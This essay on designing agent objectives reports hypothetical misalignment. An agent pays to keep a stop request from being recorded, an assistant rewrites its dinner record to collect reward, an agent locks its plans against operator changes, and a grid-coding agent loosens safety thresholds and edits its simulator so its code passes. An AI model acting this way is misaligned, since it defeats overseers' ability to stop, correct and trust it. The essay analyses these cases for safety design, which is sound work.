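Suppose continuing to work is worth 10 to an agent and stopping is worth 0, and the designer subtracts 20 if the agent continues after a recorded request to stop. Once a request is recorded, the agent stops. But it would give up almost 10 to keep the request from being recorded. Making the penalty larger doesn't help, because the agent never incurs it.

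Goals about the past can also lead an agent to protect its records. If an assistant serving the diner who wants variety loses its record of last night's dinner, it has to guess between Italian and Thai and will be wrong half the time. If a varied pair of dinners is worth 1 and a repeated pair is worth 0, the record is worth 0.5. Protecting the record is harmless as long as the goal concerns what she actually ate. But if the reward is calculated from the record, the assistant can change "Italian" to "Thai", serve Italian again, and still get the full reward.

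Agents with Markov rewards also value records that help them work out their present situation. But the diner's assistant needs its record even if it can observe everything about the present. Designers can keep such a record where the agent can't write to it, as they should with the rest of the machinery that computes the reward.

Dynamic inconsistency gives an agent a reason to restrict its own later choices. The agent that kept putting off work had a plan it valued at 3.20 but ended up with a future worth 1.00. If it foresaw this, it would give up as much as 2.20 in value today to lock in the plan. People do something similar when they set themselves early deadlines. An agent that maximizes a sum with a fixed discount factor has no reason to give up anything for such a lock, because it expects to carry out its plan anyway.

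A lock of this kind could also keep the operators from changing the schedule. Consistent agents can pose this problem too, since an agent with any goal about the future may be less likely to achieve it if somebody changes that goal. But an inconsistent agent has a reason to restrict its future choices even when nobody else is involved. An agent that simply keeps to its plans, as Thornley wants, would not need a lock, but its designers would have to make sure it can still accept a new plan from them.

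### Objectives that judge only outcomes

Any of these goals might still leave out something important. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies how harmful such an omission could be. It calls an objective consequentialist if it scores outcomes without regard to the actions that produced them. An outcome can be a whole sequence of observations, so the analysis covers both additive and non-additive goals.

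In one example, a coding agent maintains the software of an energy grid, and its objective rewards it for preventing outages and passing safety simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the code still passes. The risk of a large blackout comes from the agent's skill, since an incompetent agent would do little damage here.

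Their main theorem gives a lower limit on how much information about the designer's preferences the objective must contain if a fully capable agent is to be safe on average:

bits ≥ (1/p) × [V log₂(V/v) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − v))]

V is the lowest average value that counts as safe, and v is slightly more than what the agent would achieve by maximizing an unrelated objective. p is the average chance that a capable agent could bring about the easiest outcome. If outcomes are rarely attainable, the objective must identify many safe ones so that the agent can attain at least one.

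If V = 0.5, v = 0.01 and p is one in a million, the bracket is about 2.3, so the objective needs about 2.3 million bits. That is roughly 300 kilobytes, less than many photographs. Marklund and colleagues expect far more in practice, because describing a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. Their conclusion therefore depends on these estimates as well as on the theorem.

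The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome tells us nothing about the others. But people who dislike one blackout will probably dislike the next, and an agent can learn this in training. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with equal value, but the groups must still be independent of each other. They argue that the extension helps little if similar outcomes tend to be attainable together.

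Dropping the additive form gives no protection here. Giving safety strict priority doesn't either, since somebody still has to specify which outcomes are disasters. Marklund and colleagues suggest either limiting the agent's capabilities, for example by keeping its behavior close to that of an earlier model, or letting it keep learning what people want while it works. Their theorem assumes the objective is fixed at the start. It also doesn't apply to objectives that judge actions directly, such as imitating a person. Such an objective can still be additive, for example if it sums scores for single actions.

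### Faithful goals and readable ones

A goal that fits someone's preferences more closely is often harder to check. With ten dishes, a Markov reward for dinners is just ten numbers, which anyone can read. Adding last night's dinner to the state makes a hundred, but they still fit in a table on one page, where it is easy to see that repeating a dish is never worthwhile. A neural network that scores whole months of dinners could capture more of what the diner likes, but a capable agent would look for a history with an absurdly high score, and nobody could check all 10³⁰ histories for one.

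The form of a goal is partly a free choice. Abel and Ho distinguish a goal's form from its meaning, as linguists distinguish syntax from semantics, and two forms have the same meaning if they rank everything the same way. The diner's taste for variety can therefore be written as either a function of whole histories or a table with one remembered dinner. The table is better because people can inspect it and see which record the agent will have a stake in.

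An agent's behavior can still be hard to predict when each part of its goal is readable. In another of Abel and Ho's examples, one goal has a rat seeking a big piece of cheese and a small one to the left, while a second goal has it seeking the same big piece and a small one to the right. Averaging the best routes for these two goals takes the rat straight to the big piece and past both small ones. Predicting what an agent will do with a combined goal therefore requires working it out for the whole goal, even after checking every part.

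A dinner planner's objective should probably match people's preferences as closely as possible, since a mistake only leads to one dull evening. For an agent that runs an energy grid, a short objective with known gaps seems safer than a learned one that fits better on average, as long as people can still stop the agent and fill the gaps. With the short objective, they at least know which of their preferences the agent will ignore.
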